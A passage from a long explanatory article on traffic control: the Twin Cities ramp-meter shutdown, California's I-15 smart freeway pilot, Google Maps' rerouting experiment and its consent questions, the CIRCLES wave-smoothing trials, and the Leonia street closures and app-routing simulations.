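The two algorithms that were best for drivers who kept their routes were the worst for drivers who switched. With those algorithms, the automated vehicles still settled, but traffic moved to the worse pattern. A city that chose an algorithm by testing it on drivers who never switch would have chosen badly. A fixed 10% chance of switching is also a crude model of a driver.

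Lazar and colleagues say that their control method does not require their particular model of drivers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the model accurately predicted the choices of online workers playing a congestion game, which gives it some support. The players were not making real trips, such as collecting children or buying medicine, so the experiment tested how people respond to delay but not their other reasons for choosing a route.

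Studies with participants can also show what it is like to share a road with these vehicles. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, at junctions where it was unclear who should go first. Participants had more positive experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour following familiar social norms than with cars that always yielded or never did. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports that researchers who develop controllers that predict human responses tend to report measures centred on the automated car instead.

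## Road experiments: ramp meters that hold drivers back

In 2000, after drivers in Minneapolis and Saint Paul complained about being held back by ramp meters, the Minnesota legislature ordered a study. The state's transport department switched off about 430 meters for six weeks, and researchers compared traffic with and without them and interviewed drivers. In June 2026, a county in California began a two-year trial of meters that may hold drivers for four minutes or more.

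### How a ramp meter works

A motorway slows down at an on-ramp when cars join faster than drivers can make room for them. Traffic lights on nearby streets make this worse by releasing cars in groups, known as platoons. If ten cars reach the merge together, drivers in the nearest lane brake or change lanes, those behind them brake too, and a queue can form on the motorway. Once it forms, fewer cars per minute usually get past the merge, because each driver has to speed up again. A short burst of traffic can therefore reduce the road's capacity for as long as the queue lasts.

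A ramp meter breaks up platoons by letting cars through one at a time in each lane. It can also stop a queue from forming on the motorway by holding some cars back. In an invented example, a motorway carries 6,000 cars an hour past a merge when traffic flows freely, but only 5,400 once a queue forms. In one hour, 5,400 drivers arrive on the motorway and 900 on the ramp. The meter lets 600 of the 900 join.

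| | No meter | Meter |
|---|---|---|
| Cars past the merge in the hour | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| Cars still waiting at the end | 900 | 300 |
| Total time lost during the hour | 450 hours | 150 hours |
| Wait for the last driver to arrive | 10 minutes | 30 minutes on the ramp, none on the motorway |

The meter cuts total delay by two thirds, but all the remaining delay falls on the drivers using the ramp, and the longest wait triples. In reality, many of those drivers would give up and take local streets.

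Controllers calculate the release rate from sensors in the road. ALINEA, the established controller that Mehamlia and colleagues used for comparison, usually applies this rule:

new rate = old rate + K · (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

Occupancy is the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a sensor on the motorway just past the ramp, so it rises as traffic gets denser. K sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose K is 70, the target is 20%, the sensor measures 22% and the meter has been releasing 740 cars an hour. The new rate is

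740 + 70 × (20 − 22) = 600

or one car every six seconds.

This rule doesn't measure the ramp, so the result is 600 whether three cars are waiting or 300, and whether the queue fits on the ramp or blocks the junction behind it. Unlike the simulated agent that stopped on the ramp, ALINEA normally keeps letting cars through.

Designers can add sensors that detect a long queue and raise the release rate. They can also coordinate several ramps. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Is Coordinated Ramp Metering (CRM) Improving California Traffic Safety and Congestion?* (2020), coordinated systems set their release rates based on traffic volumes on both the ramps and the freeway.

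### The Twin Cities shutdown

Minnesota's transport department first tested ramp meters in 1969. Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014) explains that they became much more common in the 1990s, when new roads were getting harder to build and the department's leaders saw meters as a way to get more out of existing ones. By 2000, meters controlled access to about 210 miles of freeway, and some of the public doubted they worked.

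The department hired a consultancy, Cambridge Systematics, to carry out the official study, *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). The researchers collected data for five weeks with the meters on, then for six weeks in October and November with them off. They measured traffic on four freeway corridors and carried out 1,500 telephone surveys, half before the shutdown and half during it.

| Measure | Change with the meters off |
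|---|---|
| Average wait at a ramp | 2.3 minutes shorter |
| Travel time on about nine miles of freeway | 2.5 minutes longer (22%) |
| Freeway traffic volume | 9% lower |
| Total distance driven on the freeway at peak times | 14% lower |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | 91% higher |
| Peak-period crashes, adjusted for season | 26% higher |
| Travel time on the main local roads studied | No significant change |

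The meters therefore let the freeways carry more traffic at higher speeds, but they saved little time for drivers who waited at them. Someone who waited the average time at a ramp and then drove nine miles arrived about 11 seconds sooner than without meters. If the saving was the same for every mile, a driver had to travel more than eight miles to make up for the wait. A three-mile trip took about a minute and a half longer with the meters on, while an 18-mile trip took 2.7 minutes less. On the test corridors, 46% of peak-period travellers didn't routinely meet a working meter, for example because they joined the freeway outside the metered area, so they benefited without waiting.

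Travellers' impressions broadly matched these differences. Those on the I-494 corridor thought the shutdown had lengthened their trips, while those on I-35W thought it had shortened theirs. People who started furthest from the city centre and had the longest trips were the least willing to leave the meters off.

Cambridge Systematics valued the meters' benefits at $40 million a year, but saved travel time accounted for only $247,000 of this, less than 1%. It valued more predictable trips at $25.4 million, avoided crashes at $18.2 million and lower emissions at $4.1 million, and subtracted $8 million for higher fuel use. The meters cost about $2.6 million a year to provide and run. A proxy based only on travel time would have made them look like a waste of money, because it would have left out nearly all their benefits as well as the extra fuel use.

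The fuel estimate is the weakest of these figures. It assumes that fuel use depends on average speed and ignores the extra braking and accelerating in stop-and-go traffic, which the meters reduce. Studies in four other areas had found that metering cut fuel use by 6% to 13%.

### How far to trust the comparison

A shutdown is a strong test because it compares the same roads and largely the same drivers a few weeks apart. But those weeks fell in autumn, when days were getting shorter and the weather worse. Crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476, an increase of 82%. Based on earlier years, the researchers expected the season alone to raise the number to 377, so they attributed only the further rise from 377 to 476, an increase of 26%, to the shutdown.

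The result depends heavily on this adjustment. If the season had raised crashes by 60% instead of the expected 44%, the estimated effect of the shutdown would have been a 14% increase. Sideswipes, which bad merging could cause, rose by 200%, while rear-end crashes rose by only 15%. This makes it more believable that the meters had prevented some crashes. Eight other studies also found 5% to 50% fewer crashes with metering.

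Drivers' habits are harder to adjust for. Some people left home earlier during the shutdown, and the researchers think others moved to local streets where nobody was counting traffic. Six weeks may not have been long enough for these changes to settle. Over several years, slower freeways might also have led people to move house or change jobs, and a short shutdown can't measure that. The estimates for the whole region are even less certain, because the researchers extrapolated them from the four corridors.

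### Why drivers wanted changes

Drivers objected to how the department ran the meters more than to metering itself. About 20% of travellers on the test corridors wanted a permanent shutdown, both before and during the experiment. Support for keeping the meters unchanged fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for modifying them rose from about 60% to 70%. Driving without the meters made people appreciate them more, but also made them more likely to say that the waits were too long and that there was too much metering in light traffic.

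Travellers mostly reported average waits of five to six minutes, compared with a measured average of 2.3 minutes over the whole peak period. Cambridge Systematics notes that people typically perceive a wait as about twice as long as it is. However, the reported waits were consistent with measurements for the busiest hour, so drivers may have been describing that hour fairly accurately.

The meters also affected people near the ramps. With the meters off, queues at all but a few ramps stopped spilling back into neighbouring junctions. Officials elsewhere had already restricted metering for similar reasons. In Seattle, a compromise with neighbourhood groups limited one meter to the evening peak. Cambridge Systematics reports that officials in Detroit, concerned about fairness, metered ramps near the city centre only in the direction with less traffic.

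*Ramp Meters on Trial* (2002), another analysis of the shutdown, found mixed results and called for a control algorithm that explicitly considers delay on the ramps. This supports the view that an incomplete objective was part of the problem. However, a controller that weighted every minute of delay equally would still have made some drivers wait.

### Limiting the wait

When the department switched the meters back on in December 2000, it ran them for fewer hours, made them turn green sooner, and left several flashing yellow, which let drivers through without stopping. Cambridge Systematics recommended a new policy that would balance traffic flow against safety and "public consensus regarding queue length at meters". It suggested ramp waits as one possible criterion but did not set a maximum.

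A cap on waits protects drivers on the ramp, but it can shift the delay to drivers on the motorway. Suppose the meter in the invented example must not hold anyone for more than four minutes. If it releases 600 cars an hour, the queue reaches that limit at 40 cars. Since 900 drivers an hour arrive, this takes eight minutes. From then on, the meter has to release cars as fast as they arrive, and a queue may form on the motorway. The city could avoid this by building more road, persuading some drivers to travel later or spreading the delay over several ramps.

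Minnesota's experience is consistent with such a trade-off. U.S. DOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), a federal summary of the follow-up study, reports that travel times on the four test corridors rose by 5% to 10% between 2000 and 2001. U.S. DOT also reports that the share of commuters who wanted a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14% over the same period. Gentler metering may have increased public support while making the freeways somewhat slower. But traffic can also change from year to year for other reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the six-week shutdown.

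### California's pilot on Interstate 15

On 1 June 2026, the Riverside County Transportation Commission (RCTC) switched on what it calls California's first "smart freeway", an eight-mile stretch of northbound Interstate 15 through Temecula and Murrieta. In the two-year, $33 million pilot, meters on three ramps work together and message signs recommend speeds to drivers (RCTC, 2026). Road sensors measure traffic volumes, speeds and travel times, and the system lets more or fewer cars enter the freeway as conditions change.

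Without traffic, the stretch takes about ten minutes to drive, but in the afternoon peak it can take 25 to 45, according to TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026). The same article, drawing on an SFGate interview, says that drivers could wait four minutes or more at a ramp. RCTC warns only of a "slightly longer wait". For a driver whose freeway trip takes 35 minutes, an extra four-minute wait saves time overall only if the freeway trip shortens by more than four minutes, or about 11%. Drivers who join at Winchester Road, the last of the three ramps, have less of the stretch left to drive, so they can save less time. Drivers already on the freeway when they enter the county can benefit without stopping at a meter.

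RCTC's spokesperson, David Knudsen, told SFGate that artificial intelligence does not manage the system, which instead makes adjustments based on data from its sensors. That doesn't settle whether the system treats drivers on the ramps well, because a system can ignore their waiting time without using AI, as ALINEA's one-line formula does. It would be more useful to know the weight the Temecula system gives to a minute of waiting on the ramp and how long it is allowed to hold a driver there.

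RCTC's web page for the *I-15 Smart Freeway Pilot Project* says that the meter is "not meant to hold drivers on the ramp" and that sensors monitor the ramp queues as well as the freeway. At Temecula Parkway, the engineers moved the meter closer to the freeway to make room for more waiting cars, and opened the former carpool lane to everyone. At Rancho California Road, drivers on one of the ramps may use the shoulder as an extra lane when signs show that it is open. These changes make it less likely that a queue will reach the street, but they don't shorten the wait.

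In an opinion piece for Streetsblog California, the environmental planner Sean Noonan argues that metering can still move congestion from the freeway to local streets. He says longer queues could delay buses, encourage drivers to cut through other streets and make travel less safe for people outside cars. He also objects that the project gives buses no priority and that smoother traffic tends to attract more driving. Noonan presents no measurements from Temecula. The spillback in Minnesota makes part of his concern credible, but the study there found no significant change in traffic on the main local roads it observed.

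RCTC argues that the county can't build its way out of congestion and that meters cost a fraction of what new lanes would. It also expects fewer rear-end collisions, cleaner air and more punctual service on an express bus route that uses the freeway. Results elsewhere give some support to the claims about traffic. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that coordinated metering improved efficiency on two other major California roads, and TechSpot mentions travel times about 20% lower in Denver. The Denver figure is close to the Minnesota result, since a 22% increase without meters corresponds to an 18% reduction with them. TechSpot also gives a much larger reduction for Australia, 35% to 65%, but doesn't explain how it was measured, so it is a poor guide to what Temecula should expect.

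### What the pilot can measure

RCTC has not yet shown whether the meters work. Its project page listed updates through August 2026 but no results. The commission first promised a public dashboard of traffic data for spring 2026, then for the end of the year.

The comparison will also be harder to interpret than Minnesota's. RCTC's *Baseline data collection period underway along northbound I-15 in Temecula* (2026) describes 90 days of measurements that began in February, before the meters started. Comparing those months with the summer would mix the effect of the meters with that of school holidays and seasonal travel. In August, RCTC's *Smart Freeway Construction Update* (2026) reported that Caltrans, the state transport department, was building auxiliary lanes along much of the same stretch. Caltrans says one of them will link the northbound on-ramp at Rancho California Road to the Winchester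 Road exit, to make merging and leaving easier. If the new lanes speed up traffic, a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the meters' effect. Construction could also slow traffic and make the meters look worse than they are.

RCTC describes its baseline measures as traffic volumes, speeds and travel times on the freeway. They don't include waits on the ramps or delays on nearby streets, so an evaluation based on them alone could make the pilot look successful even if most of the delay had only moved from the freeway to those places. RCTC already has sensors that monitor the ramp queues, and it could publish those waits beside the freeway times. It could also switch the meters off for several weeks once the new lanes are open, then compare whole trips, including waits on the ramps.

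## Road experiments: rerouting drivers, and whether they comply

In a six-month experiment in ten US cities, Google Maps recommended slightly slower routes to a small share of drivers on some days but not others, in order to relieve congested roads. This intervention is less visible to drivers than a ramp meter. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, reports the results. In theory, such detours can move traffic from the user equilibrium towards the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time. The experiment tested whether advice alone could do some of this on real roads.

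### A penalty that only the algorithm sees

Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the method in *The power of collaboration*. In each city, the researchers picked roughly 100 road segments with recurring jams. They increased the routing algorithm's penalty for trips through those segments, so that it favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar kinds of road.

Suppose a driver's usual route takes 20 minutes and crosses one of these segments, while another route takes 20.5. If the algorithm adds an imaginary minute to the first, it ranks the second as quicker and the app recommends it. A driver whose next-best route takes 24 minutes still gets the usual one. Like a toll, the penalty diverts the drivers who lose least by switching. Drivers can see a toll and decide whether to pay it, but here the algorithm made that comparison for them.

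Under 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation. The new routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, according to *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. In San Francisco, for example, Google Maps sent some drivers to Interstate 280 instead of Highway 101, and those who stayed on 101 saved about 30 seconds or more.

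Rerouting so few drivers can help because a small excess of cars can start a queue. If a road can carry 6,000 cars an hour and 6,100 arrive, 100 are still waiting at the end of the hour. If 2% of the drivers, or 122, go another way, no queue forms. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who took no part in the study, told reporters that moving a few cars makes a noticeable difference when a main road is close to saturation.

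### Why Google switched whole days

Google used a switchback design, alternating daily between the altered algorithm (treatment days) and the normal one (control days). Each day's algorithm handled every trip in the city that met one of the chosen segments.

Picking drivers at random and comparing them with everyone else on the same day would have been simpler but would have given the wrong answer, because the detours also affect the other drivers. Suppose each diverted driver loses 30 seconds and each driver left on the main road gains 20. The diverted drivers would finish 50 seconds behind the others, and the scheme would look purely harmful, even though the others were quicker only because of the detours. Comparing whole days avoids this error because everyone on the road that day experiences the same traffic.

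Days differ in weather and in how many people travel, but six months of switching should average out most of that. Slower changes, such as a faster road gradually persuading more people to drive, are harder to detect. A scheme that disappears every other day gives people little reason to change their habits, and some of those who do may also drive on control days. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a city's drivers receive different advice for a day, but it is weaker evidence about a permanent scheme.

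The researchers estimated the effects with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It gives each city and hour its own effect but estimates these effects jointly, so a city with noisy data gets a result closer to the average of the rest. This makes the estimates steadier, but it also means that the results from the ten cities are not fully independent of one another.

### What changed on the roads

| Measure | Median change on treatment days |
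|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | about 2% higher |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | 0.5% to 1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | about 0.35% higher |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | about 0.5% higher |

The figures for all affected segments matter most, because they include the roads that received the diverted cars. If speed had risen only on the targeted segments, Google might have moved the jams elsewhere. Arora and Kreidieh report that the estimates for this wider group were less certain but still positive. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which had a smaller increase.

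Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 4.6% in Los Angeles, where the scheme targeted freeways. A hostile opinion piece, RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), puts the rise in Atlanta at 3.3%.

Higher speeds don't always mean shorter trips, as the simulated car on the on-ramp showed. The study also estimated trip times, but press accounts of them differ. unwire.hk reports that travel time on congested segments fell by about 0.7%. RedState gives 0.69% for every road the test affected, and an average saving of 0.25% of a trip. A 2% rise in speed on a segment cuts the time spent there by about 2%, so the 0.7% is probably for longer journeys that include such a segment.

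Even the smallest of these figures implies an overall gain. If 1,000 people each make a 30-minute trip, a 0.25% saving is 4.5 seconds each, or 75 minutes altogether. If 20 of them take a detour that adds 30 seconds, they lose ten minutes between them. The group therefore saves time overall, whether or not the average already includes the detours. Hardly anyone would notice, though. RedState points out that an ordinary commute varies about 40 times as much from day to day, which would be three minutes on this trip.

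Accounts of the emissions savings also differ. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent per city per year. unwire.hk gives over 1,000 tonnes, about as much as 200 cars emit, while *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*, on the Dutch site iPhoned, gives up to 1,000. According to another Dutch report, iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden*, the researchers calculated this saving for long-term use and did not measure it during the test. On unwire.hk's conversion, even 5,000 tonnes would equal the emissions of only about 1,000 cars, so the main argument for the scheme is the time it saves.

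### Who takes the detour

If an average of 2% of trips involve a detour, every driver could be taking one once in 50 trips, or a few drivers could be taking one on every treatment day. The first arrangement would suit nearly everyone. With the figures above, a commuter would lose 30 seconds on one trip and gain 4.5 seconds on each of the other 49, a net gain of more than three minutes.

The second arrangement seems closer to what Google did. The algorithm penalised the same segments for everyone, and Google did not choose trips at random. A commuter with two nearly equal routes would therefore tend to get the slower one whenever the treatment was on, while a neighbour with no good alternative never would. Taking turns would spread the delay more fairly, but it would send some drivers on longer detours, because not everyone has an alternative that adds only half a minute.

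Rerouting also burdens residents of the roads that receive the traffic, which travel time does not measure. Google limited the burden by moving drivers between similar types of road, such as from one major highway to another in San Francisco. Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer for the city, still worried about apps that send drivers through residential streets, and argued that the real way to cut delay and pollution is to have fewer cars on the road.

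### Whether drivers agreed

Arora and Kreidieh describe the benefits of the experiment but do not say whether anyone asked or told the drivers. In September 2026, iPhoned reported that Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities had known about the test, and that it was unclear whether drivers had. RedState states that Google told none of them.

The first argument for the experiment is that it asked little of people. The alternatives took about as long as the usual routes, and everyone on the roads where traffic eased benefited, including people who don't use the app. Drivers could also ignore the recommendation. As iCulture points out, they can compare routes and travel times in the app before setting off. If the displayed times were accurate, a driver who checked could have found the faster route on any day of the experiment.

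But few people check, because they use a navigation app so that they don't have to. Most would assume that the first route listed is the best one for them, and a driver who doesn't know that the app has started to weigh other people's time has no particular reason to look. Being able to refuse the route protected those drivers much less than it would have if Google had announced the change.

In his commentary for Estonian public radio, *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, Kristjan Port is more relaxed about the loss of control. He argues that drivers hand over countless small decisions as soon as they start the directions, and that opening the app is itself a free decision to be led. He sees the machine that people are building to manage the freedoms they give up as new, and he expects the same logic to spread to electricity, doctors' appointments and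 education. His argument works well for ordinary navigation but is weaker here, because someone who agrees to be led quickly to a destination has not obviously agreed to arrive later for the benefit of strangers.

Google could have told all its users that the app would favour less crowded routes on some days, without saying which, and let them opt out. A warning might have changed how drivers behaved, but this approach would have avoided most of that problem, and the comparison between days would still have worked. Google would also have learned how many people objected by counting those who opted out.

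RedState also complains that outsiders can't check the results. Google released its statistical code but keeps the trip and traffic data confidential, and RedState says every author works or has worked for Google Research. Reviewers for *Nature Cities* did examine the paper, but without the data no city can rerun the analysis for its own streets, which is a limitation if Google wants cities to rely on such schemes.

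### Why the researchers kept the gains small

Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the paper, says that the team deliberately made only "marginal" changes. If a road becomes much faster, people who used to avoid it start driving there and fill the freed space, which planners call induced demand. On the road that can carry 6,000 cars an hour, detours for 122 drivers leave 5,978. If the free-flowing road then attracts 100 new drivers, there are 78 too many and the queue returns. The 122 diverted drivers are still taking the long way round, and Port remarks that they would then have been made fools of.

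The new drivers benefit because they make trips they previously thought weren't worth the delay. If the objective counts only travel time, those trips worsen the score, so an optimiser could score better by keeping improvements too small for anyone to notice.

A notice about 30-second detours would be consistent with Bayen's caution, because new drivers respond to a faster road and the notice would not make the road any faster. Bayen has argued that navigation apps should have to cooperate with government traffic agencies for the good of all drivers, according to ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*. California may move slightly in that direction. By 11 September 2026, its legislature had passed AB 2015, which would require the state's transport agency to study how these apps affect highways and local roads and report by January 2028. The bill was then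 awaiting the governor's decision. Google has not announced that it will make the altered routing standard.

### Smoothing traffic near Nashville

Researchers can also change traffic without advising anyone, by adding a few cars that drive differently. In November 2022, a project called CIRCLES sent 100 partly automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) called this the largest traffic experiment ever with automated vehicles on an open highway. The project's general goal, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), was to improve the energy efficiency of freeway traffic by at least 10%.

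The target was the stop-and-go wave. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes lightly, each driver behind brakes slightly harder to keep a safe distance, until someone has to stop. The stoppage then travels backwards even though nothing is blocking the road. Every driver who passes through the wave wastes fuel by braking and accelerating again.

An earlier experiment on a circular track showed that one car can break this pattern. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 or 22 cars drove around a single lane 260 metres long. In one run, a wave had formed after 93 seconds, and by 327 seconds a controlled car was damping it. *Control of multi-agent systems* adds that the wave came back when the car returned to ordinary driving, which is good evidence that the car had been suppressing it. In some runs a trained driver controlled the car instead of a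 computer, so the technique depends less on automation than on a driver's willingness to drive differently from everyone else.

The track had no other lanes, so nobody could react by changing lanes. On a highway this matters, because a car that drives steadily through a wave has to let a gap open in front of it. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 15 metres per second and 5, for 20 seconds each, while the controlled car holds the average of 10. During the fast phase, the gap grows by

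(15 − 10) × 20 = 100 metres

and during the slow phase it shrinks again by the same amount. If each car takes up 15 metres of road, including the space in front of it, six drivers from the next lane can fill most of that gap, and the controlled car then has to brake with everyone else.

Each car that cuts in delays the drivers behind by only about 1.5 seconds at that speed, but the delay may feel longer to a driver who sees 100 metres of open road in front of the car ahead. Some will make the individually sensible choice to overtake and fill the gap, which can undo the smoothing for everyone.

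The smoothing survived in at least one published case on I-24. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. Drivers in neighbouring lanes were free to move into the car's gap, but any cutting in did not cancel the effect. The researchers could observe ordinary traffic as well as their own car because Tennessee had installed cameras along a stretch of the road. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes 276 cameras over 4.2 miles, with software that reconstructs each vehicle's path.

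The finding concerns one car and the smoothness of traffic, so it doesn't establish that the project reached its 10% energy target. The CIRCLES researchers built formulas that estimate fuel use in grams per second from a vehicle's speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road. These formulas are better suited to this than the average speeds used in the Minnesota ramp-meter study, because two drivers who cover a mile in the same time can burn quite different amounts of fuel.

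Nobody behind the controlled car received advice or a choice of route, so the test did not measure compliance.

### Following a route and accepting a sacrifice

Compliance means the share of drivers who follow the advice they receive. Google's headline figure of under 2% is the share of trips for which the advice changed, not compliance. The shift of traffic in Atlanta shows that some drivers followed the new routes, but Arora and Kreidieh don't say how many. If half of the drivers given new routes followed them, the measured gains came from diverting less than 1% of trips.

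The missing compliance rate hardly matters for judging the scheme as Google ran it. The comparison between days measures the effect of changing the recommendations, and the result already includes drivers who ignored them. A city that repeated the experiment under similar conditions could expect a broadly similar gain without knowing how many drivers complied.

The compliance rate matters once the city wants drivers to take longer detours. Drivers who follow an unexplained 30-second detour may trust the app, or may not have noticed the detour. Either way, their compliance is weak evidence that they would accept five minutes, or even 30 seconds, if they knew the reason. In the invented bridge example, too, compliance with detours that added no travel time was a poor guide to compliance with detours that did.

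One way to find out is to ask. In a choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary routes, such as a quick one and a slower one that eases congestion for others, and vary the times. They can then fit a formula such as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b·m − s))

where P is the share of people who accept a detour of m minutes, b is how much they dislike each extra minute, and s is how strongly the common good attracts them. People split evenly when m equals s/b, so this ratio is the number of minutes that a typical person would give up.

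However, people give up nothing by answering a questionnaire, and most like to appear public-spirited. In the invented figures below, b = 0.5 throughout, and the common good has a strength of 1.5 in a survey but only 0.5 on the road, where the same people may be late for work.

| Extra time | Would accept, in the survey | Accept, on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 78% | 56% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 27% |
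| 6 minutes | 18% | 8% |

A planner who trusted this survey would expect half of drivers to accept a three-minute detour, but only about a quarter would. The error would be hard to spot with very short detours, because most drivers accept those both in the survey and in practice.

Observing drivers on the road shows what they do when the delay is real, but not why they do it. A fair comparison with surveys would offer the same people the same detour, with the same explanation, first in a survey and then on the road. Google's drivers can't provide the road half of that comparison because, as far as anyone has shown, they didn't know that the app's route would delay them to save others time. That they followed the route is therefore not evidence that they were willing to accept the delay.

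### Paying people to change

A city that doubts drivers will reroute out of generosity can offer them something in return. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes an algorithm that sends individual offers to drivers' phones. The algorithm uses each driver's preferences and overall traffic data to choose offers that would minimise total travel time or another total, such as carbon emissions. The paper reports that congestion on highways and main roads fell by up to 11% in its experiments, but this result depends on how well the algorithm predicts which offers drivers would accept.

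Personal offers are attractive because they are cheap. On the invented bridge, 600 drivers had to divert and only 500 would do so unpaid. If the other 100 would each accept £1, paying only them costs £100, while paying everyone who diverts costs £600. But the cheaper scheme pays drivers because they were unwilling to divert for free. Once the other 500 learn this, some will refuse to divert until they also receive an offer, and the algorithm's record of their preferences will no longer be accurate.

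Rewards have changed real commuters' behaviour. The Living Library's *App pays commuters to take routes that ease congestion* describes a programme among 20,000 employees of the Indian company Infosys, in which 17% of traffic shifted to off-peak times within six months. The participants knew what they were being asked to do and what they would get for it. However, they changed when they travelled, not which road they took. Someone who leaves home earlier may get a quicker trip as well as the reward, while a driver who takes a slower route for others' benefit has only the reward to make up for the lost time.

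## Observation of navigation apps and energy-saving systems

Most navigation apps look for the quickest route for each user, so they don't send drivers on slower routes to save time for strangers. The quickest route can still cause problems for the people who live along it. The best-known case is Leonia, a New Jersey borough of 1.6 square miles near the George Washington Bridge into New York.

### How Leonia closed its streets

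For years, commuters who knew the area had cut through Leonia when traffic backed up at the bridge. Then apps such as Waze and Google Maps showed everyone the shortcut, and when Leonia's main streets filled up, the apps sent drivers down residential ones. In CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*, the mayor, Judah Zeigler, describes drivers following a string of turns to save three minutes, and a resident says it sometimes took her 10 or 15 minutes to leave her driveway.

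Zeigler said that about 4,000 cars used to enter the town during the rush hours, and 12,000 when there was a tie-up at the bridge (BTPM, *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*, 2018). Some of those extra cars would probably have come without the apps, since drivers had always left the highway when traffic was bad.

Leonia asked the app companies for help, but Zeigler said they could remove streets from their algorithms only if access to those streets was restricted. A route planner compares only roads that its map shows as open, so the town could change the routes without anyone changing the planner's objective. From 22 January 2018, the town closed 60 streets to outsiders from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day. Drivers without a windscreen tag or proof of business in the town would face a $200 fine, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb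 Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018).

Traffic moved back to the main roads within months. Leonia's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that the town had never enforced the ban, so fines can't explain the change. Publicity probably deterred some drivers. On the day the closure began, the police chief, Tom Rowe, told WNYC that he had already seen fewer cars since the town announced the rules in December, because word had spread. Changes to the apps' routes may also have helped. Before the closure, Rowe had found that the apps drop side streets that a town closes to outsiders by law, and he told CBS News that people "will do whatever the app tells them to do".

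The closure also affected people it was not meant for. Shops complained that they were losing customers, and the town reworded its signs. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that parents driving their children to school said they were being stopped. In the imagined city, an optimiser closes a street to a mother collecting her child because its objective leaves her out. Leonia's officials wanted to let such parents through, but it was hard to distinguish them from commuters under a rule based on windscreen tags.

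Jacqueline Rosa, a commuter who sued Leonia, argued that the ban pushed traffic into neighbouring towns and that if every town did the same, everyone would have to use the highway. Nearby Weehawken had already introduced similar restrictions. In August 2018 a judge declared Leonia's ordinances void because they affected a state road and the town lacked state approval (*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso, 2018). He also ordered Leonia to tell the app companies that the streets were open again.

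Leonia passed narrower ordinances, citing slower police, fire and ambulance response times among its concerns, but the state's transport commissioner refused them. An appeal court found that she had not properly investigated the traffic and sent the case back to her in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2020). She refused again, and the court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2022).

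In her second refusal, she found that the state's traffic counts did not show that Leonia's rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge through local streets. This finding raises a doubt about the whole story. The court's opinion doesn't date those counts, so they may not describe the worst days of 2017. But Leonia's own case relied heavily on a report from 1998, which is older than the apps. The residents' accounts and the effect of the closure make it likely that the apps sent many drivers through the town, but nobody established how many.

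People elsewhere have resisted in less official ways. BTPM mentions a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, who reported fake car accidents to disrupt Waze's algorithm. If the app accepts such a report, it sends drivers away from a clear street, and its traffic data become less reliable for everyone.

### What happens as more drivers use an app

In *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues studied how navigation apps affect whole cities by feeding real route suggestions into simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They generated realistic trips from the GPS records of thousands of private cars, then requested routes for those trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, MapBox and three versions of TomTom (fastest, shortest and "eco").

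In each run, a set share of the cars followed one service's suggestions. The rest did not know what other drivers would do and took a slightly lengthened version of the fastest route, to imitate imperfect human choices. The researchers raised the share from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and repeated each step ten times with different cars.

When few drivers used the app, the number of road segments in use rose slightly, by about 1% at most. The number fell once the share of drivers using the app passed a threshold of roughly 25% to 50%. The table shows the results when every driver followed the app. The ranges cover the different services.

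| City | Road segments in use, compared with no app | Share of CO2 emitted on major roads, without and with the app |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% fewer | 17.6% → 36.3% |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% fewer | 9.9% → 26.4% |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% fewer | 26.0% → 33.7% |

Major roads make up only about 6% of each network. Traffic concentrates on them because a service tends to give the same route to everyone making the same trip, and a small number of popular trips account for much of the traffic.

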